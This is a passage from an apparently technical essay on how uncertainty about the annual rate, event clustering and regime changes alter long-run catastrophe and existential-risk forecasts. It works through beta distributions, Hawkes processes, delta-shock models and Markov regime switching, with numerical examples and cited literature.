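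The forecaster can use this result now. The falling annual figures only divide today's 47 percent among the years, and they don't mean that the world is becoming safer. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the example of a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life. The longer an atom lasts, the longer we should expect it to go on lasting, because the observer's information changes even though the atom's physical chance of decay does not.

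### The beta-binomial calculation

Assuming only two possible rates simplifies the calculation but is artificial. The usual choice for a spread of rates is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α-1) × (1 - p)^(β-1) and whose mean is α/(α + β). After n years with k catastrophes, a Beta(α, β) belief becomes Beta(α + k, β + n - k). So α and β act like counts of years with and without a catastrophe, and their sum is roughly the number of years of evidence the estimate is equivalent to.

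Averaging the binomial formula over this distribution gives the chance of exactly k catastrophes in n years,

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(α + k, β + n - k) / B(α, β),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k years out of n and B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density add up to one. Setting k to zero gives the survival probability:

S(n) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n - 1)/(α + β + n - 1).

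This is the chain rule again, with factors that rise towards one as the number of years without a catastrophe grows. When α = 1, nearly all the terms cancel, leaving S(n) = β/(β + n).

If the annual rate follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution, its mean is 1 percent and the probability of surviving n years is S(n) = 99/(99 + n). The probability of surviving a century is 99/199, so the century risk is 50 percent. The probability of surviving 1,000 years is 99/1,099, or 9 percent, compared with 0.004 percent at a known rate of 1 percent. After n years without the event, the annual risk is 1/(100 + n), so it halves after the first century and takes another eight centuries to reach 0.1 percent. The median wait for the event is 99 years, compared with 69 at the known rate. The average wait is infinite because the distribution allows rates arbitrarily close to zero.

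Beta(1, 99) can be derived from Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord uses to introduce the subject. Laplace assumed at the start that every rate between zero and one was equally likely, and showed that after n trials without a failure, the chance of failure on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 98 years without a catastrophe, the distribution is Beta(1, 99) and the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 1 percent.

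Other beta distributions with the same mean give very different answers.

| Belief about the annual rate | Risk over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Annual risk after 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | 1% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 9.5% | 61.6% | 99.9% | 0.91% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% | 0.50% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% | 0.09% |

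Beta(10, 990) is equivalent to about a thousand years of evidence, so its projections over a century hardly differ from those of a known rate. Beta(0.1, 9.9), equivalent to only about ten years, puts two-thirds of its weight on rates below 0.1 percent and averages 1 percent because it allows a small chance of much higher rates. All four forecasters would say "1 percent" if asked about next year, so to project further they would also have to say how much a decade or century without a catastrophe would change their estimates.

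For catastrophes that can recur, the expected number in a century is still one, but the distribution changes. Replacing a known rate with a Beta(1, 99) distribution raises the chance of none from 37 to 50 percent, lowers the chance of exactly one from 37 to 25 percent, and raises the chance of three or more from 8 to 12 percent. The higher chance of three or more should concern an insurer who has to pay for every event, even though the chance of having to pay at all has fallen.

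### Why the long-run figure always falls

The direction of the correction does not depend on the beta distribution. For a horizon of n years, the survival probability at a known rate p is (1 - p)^n. Its second derivative, n(n - 1)(1 - p)^(n-2), is never negative, so the curve is convex and lies on or above each of its tangents. Taking the tangent at the mean rate m gives

(1 - p)^n ≥ (1 - m)^n - n(1 - m)^(n-1) × (p - m).

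Now average both sides over the forecaster's beliefs about p. The average of p - m is zero, so the last term disappears:

E[(1 - p)^n] ≥ (1 - m)^n.

By Jensen's inequality, the probability of surviving two or more years is higher when the annual rate p is uncertain than when p is known to equal the same mean. The two probabilities are equal for a single year, and for two years they differ by exactly the variance of p.

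The proof compares beliefs with the same mean, but people often report a different kind of average, such as the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual rate is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent, and gives the middle value as a best guess. Projecting that value at a constant rate gives a century risk of 9.5 percent, less than half the correct average over the three rates, which is 24.6 percent. Jensen's inequality still holds, because the mean rate is 0.37 percent and would give 31 percent if it were certain. Anyone correcting a published annual figure for uncertainty therefore needs to know which kind of average it is before concluding that the long-run number is too high.

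### Johnston's nuclear-war example

David Johnston argued for exchangeable models in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, after seeing a graph on Twitter that treated experts' credences in nuclear war like coin flips. The article behind the graph noted that credences of around 1 percent a year seemed to imply a more than 50 percent chance of nuclear war over a century. Johnston objected that a model with independent years and a fixed rate doesn't allow the rate to be revised, whatever happens in the meantime.

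Johnston illustrated the difference with a deliberately high starting rate of 5 percent a year. If years are independent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is 0.6 percent. In Johnston's model, which lowers the estimated rate as years pass without a war, the chance is 17 percent. A Beta(1, 19) distribution, which also has a mean of 5 percent, gives a similar result of 16 percent, and its annual risk falls to 1.7 percent after 40 years without a war.

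With inputs that Johnston considered more realistic, the independent model gave a century risk of 76 percent and the exchangeable model gave 57 percent. A century risk of 76 percent corresponds to an annual rate of about 1.4 percent, and a beta distribution with that mean and α = 1 gives 59 percent. The correction is large, but war remains more likely than not, so the example does not support the conclusion that nuclear risk is low.

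A reader asked how to infer the annual risk from an expert's century estimate. Johnston suggested treating the estimate as a noisy observation. The forecaster starts with a beta distribution for the annual rate, works out how often a century would contain a war at each possible rate, and gives more weight to rates that produce a result close to the expert's estimate. The method also needs a parameter for how noisy the expert is, which Johnston did not know how to choose. The code sketch in Johnston's reply mistakenly counts only centuries with two or more wars, instead of those with at least one.

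If the expert's figure is exact and α = 1, a risk P over n years implies β = n(1 - P)/P and an annual risk of 1/(1 + β). A 50 percent century risk then implies a 0.99 percent risk for the coming year, compared with 0.69 percent under the constant-rate conversion. For a century risk of one in six, the figures are 0.20 and 0.18 percent. Uncertainty about the annual rate lowers the century risk projected from a one-year estimate, so it must raise the one-year risk inferred from a century estimate.

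The choice of α matters a great deal, and the century risk does not determine it. With α = 0.1, a 50 percent century risk implies a risk of about 20 percent for the coming year. It would be strange to believe that nuclear war will come either very soon or probably not for a very long time, but a 50 percent century risk is consistent with that belief.

The same reader wondered whether many published long-run estimates are too high because their authors extrapolated from shorter ones. Johnston's rule of thumb was to suspect this mistake when a 100-year forecast rests on a century of data or less, or on evidence of similar strength. With far more than a century of data, the independent calculation is good enough. The Beta(10, 990) row in the table above supports the second half of the rule.

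### The parallel with uncertain discount rates

Economists value a benefit less the later it arrives, usually by multiplying it by a discount factor exp(-rt), where r is a constant discount rate. This factor has the same form as the survival probability at a known, constant hazard rate. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) proposed that when the right r is unknown, we should average the discount factors over the possible rates rather than average the rates themselves.

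The difference is large over long periods. Suppose the annual discount rate r is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, and a benefit arrives in 200 years. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent multiplies the benefit's value by 0.0003. Averaging the discount factors for the two rates instead gives 0.068, about 200 times as much, and nearly all of the 0.068 comes from the 1 percent case.

Translated into hazards, Weitzman's result describes the whole path of the annual risk. If the hazard rate is h₁ with probability q₁, h₂ with probability q₂ and so on, the effective hazard after t quiet years is

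h(t) = Σ wᵢ(t) × hᵢ, with weights wᵢ(t) proportional to qᵢ × exp(-hᵢt).

The weights shrink fastest for the highest hazards. Differentiating gives

dh/dt = -Σ wᵢ(t) × (hᵢ - h(t))².

The effective hazard falls at a speed equal to the current variance of beliefs about the annual rate. It stops falling when the only rate that remains credible is the lowest one the forecaster had considered possible, so the initial average does not affect the hazard in the long run.

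A gamma distribution over hazard rates, the continuous counterpart of the beta, makes the path explicit. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives its survival curve in closed form, and *Why wait?* (2026) writes the equivalent discount factor in terms of a mean rate and a shape parameter. With mean hazard m and shape s,

S(t) = (1 + mt/s)^(-s).

As s grows, the distribution narrows and the curve approaches exp(-mt), the constant-rate result. With s = 1, the curve is the hyperbola 1/(1 + mt). For a mean hazard of 1 percent, this gives 50 percent survival over a century and 9 percent over 1,000 years, the same as Beta(1, 99) after rounding. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) traces the hyperbolic case to a 1998 paper by Sozou, who used it to explain why people and animals discount the near future more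 steeply than the distant future. The 2019 paper also reproduces Sozou's comparison of several beliefs that have the same mean hazard but lead to different curves.

A forecaster may also be uncertain about m. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) proves that, with hyperbolic curves, the distant future then depends on the harmonic mean of the possible values, which is below the ordinary average but above the minimum. If m is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 percent, the harmonic mean is 0.75 percent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years rises from 9.1 to 11.5 percent. This increase is far smaller than the one from replacing a known rate with an uncertain one, which raised the chance of survival by a factor of about 2,000.

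The parallel is imperfect in one respect, which strengthens the argument about hazards. Weitzman's method compares values at the start of a project. An investor who compares them at the end instead averages exp(rt) and gets a discount rate that rises towards the highest possible value. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) concluded that the two approaches agree once investors plan their consumption optimally and the calculation adjusts the probabilities for risk, and that the long-run rate declines towards its lowest possible value. Survival probabilities do not raise this problem, because the ordinary rules of probability allow only one calculation, which averages the chances of surviving in each possible world.

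### Shulman's objection

The researcher Carl Shulman used Weitzman's argument to dispute the claim in *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* (MichaelDickens, 2020) that lowering risk in later centuries may matter more than lowering it in this one. The essay gave the example of a constant risk of 50 percent per century, at which humanity lasts two centuries on average. Halving the risk to 25 percent doubles that to four centuries, and halving it again doubles it to eight, so each halving is worth more than the one before.

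Shulman replied that these assumptions give civilisation about a 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ chance, or 10⁻¹²⁵⁰ at the lower rate, of lasting a million years, a typical span for a mammalian species. The arithmetic is right, but Shulman called the claim completely absurd and blamed it on modelling "as though you have infinite certainty in a constant hazard rate". A forecaster who gives even a 1 percent credence to a future with practically no risk must put the chance of surviving a million years at about 1 percent or more. A risk of 50 percent could still be a reasonable estimate for the next century. The absurd number comes only from being certain that the same rate will apply to the next ten thousand centuries.

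As an alternative, Shulman suggested a one-in-six risk this century, following Ord, and another one in six for the rest of history. Civilisation would then most likely reach a stable, safe state. If the two risks are independent, the later one makes preventing a catastrophe now between a sixth and a third less valuable than preventing one after this century's danger has passed. Shulman considered that difference too small to make preventing a later catastrophe the better choice.

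MichaelDickens answered that the constant rate was only an example, and that the thesis could still hold if the rate declined. If the risk is 10 percent this century and 90 percent over all later centuries, institutions that reduce the later risk could well be the better investment. With those numbers, cutting the later risk by one percentage point raises the chance of lasting survival nine times as much as cutting this century's risk by one point. But MichaelDickens did not think such conditions very likely, so the reply gives little reason to believe the thesis.

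The disagreement is then about how much credence a safe long-run state deserves. Shulman's objection works against anyone who assigns it zero, but a sceptic can fairly say that assigning it 1 percent, or 70 percent, is no argument that such a state exists or that we could reach it.

### How much weight to put near zero

That credence determines the long-run survival probability even when it hardly changes the probability of surviving a century. The table compares survival probabilities under four beliefs about the annual rate, each with a mean of 1 percent.

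| Belief about the annual rate | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or 2%, equally likely | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% or 1.9%, equally likely | 53% | 18% | 0.002% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Known to be 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |

The three uncertain beliefs give survival probabilities within seven percentage points of each other over a century, but over 10,000 years the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 20,000. In the first row, the probability of survival never falls below 50 percent, because the risk over any horizon can't exceed the chance that the world is vulnerable at all. In the second row, the annual rate has a floor of 0.1 percent. Ord shows that with any such floor, the survival curve eventually becomes exponential again and the benefit of further years without a catastrophe fades.

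Some distributions fall between these cases, extending down to zero without assigning positive probability to exactly zero. Ord considers a hazard rate equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K, for which long-run survival approaches 1/(Kt). If K is 2 percent, the mean is again 1 percent, and survival over 1,000 years is 5 percent, a little over half the figure for Beta(1, 99). Over very long horizons, only the density at zero matters, and the uniform distribution's is about half that of Beta(1, 99).

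Nobody can measure the probability density at very low annual rates. A century without a catastrophe has a 99.0 percent chance if the annual rate is 0.01 percent and a 99.9 percent chance if it is 0.001 percent, so observing one provides almost no evidence about which rate is correct. A projection over 10,000 years therefore mostly reflects the forecaster's assumptions about very low rates. The choice of distribution rarely matters over a decade, but over a century it is worth trying several and reporting the range.

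### If the rate does not stay put

All these results assume that the unknown rate is the same every year. The more often the rate changes, the less uncertainty about it lowers the projection. If each year's rate were drawn independently from Beta(1, 99), a year without a catastrophe would be no evidence about the next year's rate, and the century risk would return to 63 percent, the same as if the rate were known to be 1 percent. With a new draw every ten years, the risk would be 62 percent, and with one every fifty years, 56 percent.

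Weitzman expressed a similar reservation about interest rates. If rates return very slowly to a long-run average, the argument holds for distant centuries but not for the millennia beyond them. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) likewise found that the effect requires uncertainty that is highly correlated over time. It used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate the size of the effect, but forecasters of human extinction have no comparable data.

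Even when the hazard is rising, what we learn from a long record of survival can raise the expected remaining lifetime. Ord shows this for a hazard that grows as a power of time and whose scale is the only unknown. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) analyses a mixture in which some units have a constant hazard and others a hazard that rises with age. The population's hazard always falls at first, as constant-hazard units fail, but later rises, so a projection based only on the early years would wrongly extend the decline.

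An exchangeable model also ignores the order of the years, so it is unsuitable for dangers that technology has recently created or changed. In estimating the risk from engineered pathogens, it would give a decade without a catastrophe the same weight in the 1920s as in the 2020s, although nobody in the 1920s could have engineered a pathogen.

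## Allowing for shocks that last or set off further shocks

The order of events also matters when one disaster changes the chance of the next. One war can start another, and a famine leaves people less able to survive an epidemic. Extinction can happen only once, so models of this kind apply to disasters that can recur, including smaller shocks that together might cause extinction.

### Self-exciting processes

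The standard model of triggering is the self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, which Hawkes introduced in 1971. Each event raises the hazard rate for a while, and the effect then usually fades. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) gives the hazard rate in a form equivalent to

λ(t) = ν + Σ g(t - tᵢ), summing over all past events, at times tᵢ.

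Events that no earlier event triggered occur at the background rate ν, and g(u) is the extra hazard from an event u years ago. Integrating g over all later times gives the branching ratio n, the average number of events that one event triggers directly.

Each background event starts a cluster. It triggers n events on average, which trigger n² between them, and so on. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) adds up this series to get the mean cluster size,

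1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 - n).

The long-run rate of events is therefore ν/(1 - n). *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) notes that the branching ratio n is also the long-run share of events that earlier events triggered. If n is 1 or more, the expected cluster size is infinite, and *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) describes the process as exploding.

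Suppose a disaster has a long-run rate of 2 percent a year and a branching ratio of one half. The background rate is then 1 percent a year, and clusters average two events. *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes* (2022) gives cluster size as a Borel distribution, under which 61 percent of clusters contain a single event and 8 percent contain five or more.

If the events were independent, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 - exp(-2), or 86 percent. With clustering, every cluster starts with a background event. If no cluster is under way when the century begins, the chance of at least one event is therefore the chance of at least one background event, which is about 1 - exp(-1), or 63 percent. The expected number of events is still about two, provided clusters are short compared with a century.

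| Events in a century | Independent | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 86% | 63% |
| At least 2 | 59% | 41% |
| At least 3 | 32% | 27% |
| At least 4 | 14% | 19% |
| At least 5 | 5% | 13% |
| At least 10 | 0.005% | 2.8% |

Clustering lowers the chance of one, two or three events and raises the chance of four or more. A constant-rate estimate therefore overstates the chance that the disaster will happen at all, but understates the risk to an insurer or government with reserves for only three disasters. The effect grows with the branching ratio. At a ratio of 0.9 and the same long-run rate, clusters average ten events and the chance of at least one event in a century is only 18 percent.

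These results depend on what the 2 percent measures. If it is the average number of events per year and each cluster fits inside a single year, only about 1 percent of years contain an event, so the annual probability is 1 percent and the constant-rate formula gives the correct century risk of 63 percent. The mistake is to treat the average number of events as an annual probability. If clusters spread over many years, nearly 2 percent of years contain an event, and the formula overstates the century risk even when the annual probability is correct. If the 2 percent counts only background events, the century risk stays at 86 percent and the expected number of events doubles to four.

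The projection also depends on its starting date. If an event's direct effects arrive after two years on average, at a rate that decays exponentially, the hazard rate is 26 percent a year just after an event, compared with 1 percent in a long quiet period.

| Chance of another event | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Clustered, after a long quiet period | 1% | 10% | 63% |
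| Clustered, just after an event | 19% | 45% | 78% |

Someone projecting from the day after a disaster would therefore underestimate the coming decade's risk by assuming independence, and would overestimate the century's.

A disaster can also make the next one less likely, for example if it leads governments to adopt better safeguards. Disasters are then more evenly spaced than they would be by chance, and the corrections go in the opposite direction. At the extreme, if a disaster happened exactly every 50 years, the long-run rate would still be 2 percent a year, but every century would contain at least one.

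### Return periods

Engineers often describe a flood by its return period, the average time between floods of at least that size. Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015), in *Hundred years of return period*, prove that dependence between years doesn't change this average as long as the process is stationary. If 1 percent of years have such a flood, the average gap is 100 years, however the floods cluster. But dependence does change the chance of a flood within a given period.

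One model has only two states, flood years and ordinary years, and each year's chances depend only on the state of the year before. Suppose 1 percent of years are flood years, and half of flood years are followed by another. Flood years then come in runs that average two years. From a random date, the chance of a flood within a century is 40 percent, compared with 63 percent if years were independent, and the average wait for a flood is 197 years. In the century after a flood year, the chance of another is 70 percent. Half of the gaps between one flood year and the next last one year, but the average gap is still 100 years because the other gaps are much longer.

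Volpi and colleagues suggest replacing the return period with an "equivalent" one, the time over which the probability of failure reaches its usual value of 63 percent. In this example, an engineer who rebuilds a dam just after a flood faces a 63 percent chance of another within about 63 years, rather than within the 100-year return period as the engineer may expect.

When river flows follow a normal distribution and the correlation between one year's flow and the next is 0.99, the model gives about a 90 percent chance of another ten-year flood within ten years of the last, compared with 65 percent under independence. The effect is negligible when the correlation is low, and it fades for very rare floods because the extremes of correlated normal variables are nearly independent. Under other distributions, even very rare extremes can cluster, so a forecaster cannot infer how catastrophes cluster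 from the correlation between ordinary years.

### A second blow before recovery

Some disasters are survivable unless another comes too soon. A country might withstand a failed harvest, but not a second one before it has rebuilt its food stocks. Reliability engineers describe this with a delta-shock model, in which a system fails when two shocks come closer together than its recovery time.

Suppose independent shocks arrive at 5 percent a year and recovery takes ten years. The average gap between shocks is 20 years, and the chance that a gap is shorter than ten years is 1 - exp(-0.5), or 39 percent. It therefore takes 1/0.39, or about 2.5 gaps, on average to reach a short one, which is 51 years. A world that starts fully recovered also waits 20 years for its first shock, so the mean wait for collapse is 71 years. For a shock rate λ and recovery time τ, the formula is

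mean wait = 1/λ + 1/(λ × (1 - exp(-λτ))).

In *Generalized Shock Model Based On The Frequency of Shocks*, Arunachalam (2016) derives the second term, the mean wait for a system that has just had a shock. If the system fails only at the kth short gap, this mean wait is k times as long.

If the total stays at 5 percent a year, each shock triggers half a further shock on average, and triggered shocks arrive almost at once, clustering raises the mean wait from 71 to 86 years. In other cases, clustering often shortens the wait, because a triggered shock tends to strike while the world is still weak. The table compares independent and clustered shocks with the same long-run rate.

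| Shock rate and recovery time | Mean wait, independent | Mean wait, clustered | Collapse within a century, independent | Collapse within a century, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year, 10 years | 71 years | 86 years | 76% | 69% |
| 5% a year, 5 years | 110 years | 92 years | 60% | 66% |
| 1% a year, 10 years | 1,150 years | 490 years | 8% | 19% |

For a given average rate of shocks, clustering makes each background shock more dangerous but reduces the number of background shocks. Clustering raises the overall risk when the average gap between shocks is much longer than the recovery time, because two independent shocks then almost never overlap and most overlaps come from triggering. It lowers the risk when independent shocks already overlap often, because the smaller number of separate clusters then matters more. With a branching ratio of one half, the effect switches from raising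 to lowering the risk when the recovery time is about a third of the average gap between shocks. Triggered shocks that take years to arrive do less harm, because some come after the world has recovered.

The mean wait for collapse also falls, to 39 years, if triggered shocks are added to a 5 percent background rate, but this is because they double the total rate to 10 percent. Independent shocks at 10 percent a year would bring collapse even sooner, after 26 years on average. A forecaster therefore has to say whether the annual figure already includes triggered shocks before correcting for them.

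### Slow recovery and the survival curve

Even with these double blows, the survival curve can be close to that of a constant hazard. In the example with a mean wait of 71 years, the exact chance of collapse within a century is 76 percent, and a constant hazard of one in 71 a year gives the same figure after rounding. The approximation is worse over the first decade because the world starts out recovered. The exact chance of collapse in that decade is 9 percent, while the constant hazard gives 13 percent.

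Sandberg makes the same point about populations in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. In his basic model, survivors repopulate fully before the next disaster. If they recover more slowly, smaller disasters can wipe them out in the meantime. Sandberg finds that over periods much longer than the recovery time, the survival curve is still exponential, with a slightly higher hazard.

The size of the increase depends on how much of the time the world is recovering. In the earlier example of a disaster every five years and a hazard of 1 percent a year, suppose the share of disasters that kill everyone doubles from one in twenty to one in ten while people are still recovering from the previous one. If recovery takes one year, the long-run hazard is about 1.2 percent a year and the century risk rises from 63 to about 69 percent. If it takes ten years, people are recovering most of the time,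 so the hazard is about 1.8 percent a year and the century risk is about 84 percent. A constant rate can represent this sort of persistence well, but it has to reflect the usual share of years spent recovering. An estimate that assumes a fully recovered world will be too low.

Rapid growth between disasters has the opposite effect. In another of Sandberg's models, the population grows exponentially at a rate G, and the chance of a disaster larger than the population falls in proportion to the population's size raised to the power -α. The hazard therefore declines as exp(-αGt). If it starts at 1 percent a year and αG is 2 percent a year, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.5, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is 61 percent. Sandberg warns that the result may not apply if disasters grow along with the population.

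He also warns that a survival curve shows only an average across possible histories, which can hide the tail risks of strongly correlated events. Human responses to a disaster may raise or lower the risk for a long time afterwards.

### Correlated bad years in ecology

Sandberg cites two ecological papers for the view that correlated ("red") environmental noise generally raises extinction risk, but neither supports that as a general rule. Ripa and Lundberg (1996), in *Noise colour and the risk of population extinctions*, report that the risk "clearly decreases" as positive correlation grows stronger. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, call the harmful effect intuitive but say that theoretical studies disagree about whether correlation raises or lowers the risk.

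*Does red noise increase or decrease extinction risk?* (Schwager, Johst and Jeltsch, 2006) explains the disagreement by two opposing effects. Correlation makes a run of poor years more likely but at least one extremely bad year less likely in a given period. If a single extreme year can wipe out the population, or the population reacts very sharply to its environment, correlation lowers the risk. Otherwise, correlation raises the risk. In the same way, clustering makes a first disaster less likely but a second one soon afterwards more likely.

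A comparison of correlated and uncorrelated noise must also hold constant either the size of the yearly disturbances or the long-run variation. Heino, Ripa and Kaitala (2000), in *Extinction risk under coloured environmental noise*, give the example of an environment that can support 100 animals on average. With uncorrelated noise, this number has a standard deviation of 12. If disturbances of the same size feed into a process with a correlation of 0.95 between years, the long-run standard deviation is 38. Bringing it back to 12 requires shrinking the yearly disturbances by more than two-thirds, and the environment then hardly varies over a few years.

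Heino and colleagues simulated populations 10,000 times for each setting, over 50 or 1,000 generations. In a model where crowded populations tend to crash, if the yearly disturbances stayed the same, correlation between years strongly raised the 50-generation extinction risk, except at low correlations. If the long-run variance stayed the same, correlation steadily lowered the risk. If the variance over the 50 generations stayed the same, the risk fell as correlation increased, then rose slightly at high correlations. They concluded that no single time scale is correct for the comparison. Someone projecting from one year's variability will tend to find that persistence raises the risk, while someone using a very long record may find that it lowers the risk.

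Kamenev, Meerson and Shklovskii (2008), in *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment*, derived the effect mathematically for a population whose growth rate fluctuates. In their model, longer-lasting fluctuations of the same size shorten the mean time to extinction. That time grows exponentially with population size in a constant environment, but only as a power of population size under strong, brief fluctuations. If strong fluctuations last long enough, it doesn't depend on population size.

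Their formulas give only the approximate logarithm of the extinction time, but they show that longer-lasting fluctuations can bring extinction much sooner. A population that would last about a billion years in a constant environment lasts a few hundred million years if it faces moderate fluctuations (size 1 on their scale) that last a tenth of the time it needs to recover. If fluctuations of the same size last much longer than the recovery time, it lasts about a thousand years. Their result is the strongest support for Sandberg's view, though it concerns populations that gradual changes in birth and death rates can drive extinct and does not cover a disaster that kills everyone at once.

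### Storms, wars and company defaults

In *The role of serial European windstorm clustering for extreme seasonal losses* (2018), Priestley, Dacre and colleagues measured how much clustering adds to losses from European windstorms. They used 918 simulated years from a climate model, because about 36 years of comparable weather records are too few to show a one-in-200-year winter. They estimated damage from how far wind speeds exceeded a local threshold, weighted by population. Then they split the winters into three-day periods and drew from these at random to build artificial winters without clustering.

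At a return period of 200 years, the original winters had losses 10 to 20 percent higher than the shuffled ones. The largest storm generally accounted for only a quarter to a half of a winter's losses, so an insurer with only enough money to cover that storm would fall short. The 10 to 20 percent increase is smaller than those in the examples above, but it measures the total loss in a single winter and is only weak evidence of how storms cluster from one year to the next.

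Assumptions about clustering can also change the estimated return period. *On the clustering of winter storm loss events over Germany* (2014) estimates the return period of a storm series like the one in 1990 at 40 to 65 years, depending on the distribution used. For such rare series, the Poisson distribution, which treats storms as independent, clearly differs from the data. A negative binomial distribution fits better because it allows the number of storms to vary more from winter to winter.

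By contrast, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that the gaps between the starts of wars from 1823 to 2003 are statistically indistinguishable from those of a Poisson process, in which wars begin independently at a constant rate. This supports the constant-rate model for the outbreak of wars between states, although a modest amount of clustering could go undetected in a record of this length. Triggering may also affect the size of wars instead of their number, if a war that spreads to more countries counts as one war. War sizes vary enormously. In the fitted distribution, the chance that a war kills more than x people in battle falls only as about 1/x^0.53, so a projection of deaths must account for the distribution of sizes as well as the rate at which wars begin.

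Company defaults cluster, but economists disagree about why. One default may cause others, or a recession may weaken many firms at once. In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues studied American companies from 1979 to 2004 and found some evidence of more clustering than the common factors they measured could explain. They could not tell whether the excess came from contagion or from unobserved common factors. *Exploring the sources of default clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) allowed for both and found strong evidence of contagion.

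Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, used only the number of defaults in each year and found that changes in economic conditions explained most of the variance. Contagion had a small detectable effect in a model where each default adds to the danger, but in a model where a single default exposes all vulnerable firms at once, Mori could not reliably separate it from changing conditions. These results are compatible with those of Azizpour and colleagues, who used the timing of individual defaults, which annual totals leave out. A record of rare catastrophes usually has even less detail than annual default totals.

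Preventing one event can prevent others if events trigger one another, but if they cluster because of a common cause, the others remain just as likely. With triggering and a branching ratio of one half, preventing a background event also prevents one further event on average.

The choice of dependence model also affects the size of the worst outcomes. Mori compared several models of 200 firms, all with an average default rate of 2 percent and a correlation of 0.08 between any two firms. The 99 percent value at risk ranged from 29 to 70 defaults, compared with 9 if the firms were independent. Ignoring dependence would therefore be a serious error, but even models with the same average and correlation gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than two.

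## Allowing for a change of regime

A change of regime, such as the spread of a new weapon, can alter the annual risk for decades, whereas a shock that triggers others raises it only temporarily. Forecasters rarely know in advance when such a change will happen, so a regime-switching model assigns a probability to the change in each year.

### How the model works

Each regime i has an annual probability of catastrophe, pᵢ. A world that gets through a year in regime i then has a chance qᵢⱼ of starting the next year in regime j. These chances depend only on the present regime, which makes the sequence of regimes a Markov chain. The chance of surviving a year in regime i and starting the next in regime j is

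Mᵢⱼ = (1 - pᵢ) × qᵢⱼ.

These products form a matrix M, with a row for each present regime and a column for each next one. If the row vector a holds today's probabilities of being in each regime, then

S(T) = a × M × M × … × M × 1,

where M appears T times and the final 1 stands for a column of ones, which adds up the surviving worlds across regimes. With a single regime, the formula reduces to (1 - p)^T, the constant-rate result.

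### A dangerous period that may end

Suppose the world starts in a dangerous regime with an annual risk of 2 percent. After each year it survives, it has a 3 percent chance of moving permanently to a near-safe regime, where the risk is one in 100,000 a year. After the first year, the chance that it has survived and is still in the dangerous regime is 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.1 percent, and the chance that it has survived and moved to the near-safe one is 2.9 percent. After two years these figures are 90.4 and 5.7 percent, and after a century they are 0.6 and 59.1 percent. The risk over the century is therefore 40 percent, compared with 87 percent if the annual risk stayed at 2 percent.

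The dangerous regime can end in either catastrophe or safety. Each year carries about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and a 3 percent chance of reaching safety, so the century risk is close to the chance that catastrophe comes first, about 40 percent. If faster technological progress doubled both annual chances, the century risk would hardly change. If it doubled only the chance of reaching safety, the century risk would fall to 25 percent.

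The dangerous regime would last 33 years on average if no catastrophe cut it short. If it lasted exactly 33 years, the risk would be 49 percent, so not knowing its length lowers the risk. This is because the last years of a long dangerous regime add little risk, as the catastrophe has probably happened by then. The same convexity lowers the long-run figure when the annual rate is unknown.

The near-safe regime may not be permanent. If the world has a 1 percent chance each year of falling back into danger, the risk over a century rises from 40 to 52 percent. The annual risk for a surviving world then settles at about 0.36 percent instead of falling close to zero, and the catastrophe becomes practically certain in the long run.

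### A calm period that may end

Suppose the world starts in a calm regime with an annual risk of 0.1 percent, and each year has a 1 percent chance of moving permanently to a regime with an annual risk of 2 percent. The risk over a century is then 45 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if the calm regime lasted throughout.

| Risk over | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% a year | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |
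| 2% a year, may become near-safe | 16.1% | 37.3% | 40.3% |
| Constant 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% a year, may become dangerous | 1.8% | 19.0% | 44.9% |

Uncertain timing has the opposite effect here and raises the risk. The switch comes after 100 years on average. If it always came after exactly 100 years, the risk over the century would still be 9.5 percent, so the extra risk comes from the chance of an early switch.

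For a forecaster who cannot observe the regime, the annual risk rises from 0.1 percent to 0.65 percent after 50 years without a catastrophe and 0.86 percent after 100. It levels off at 1.1 percent rather than reaching 2 percent because worlds that switched early are less likely to have survived, so a surviving world has probably switched fairly recently or not at all.

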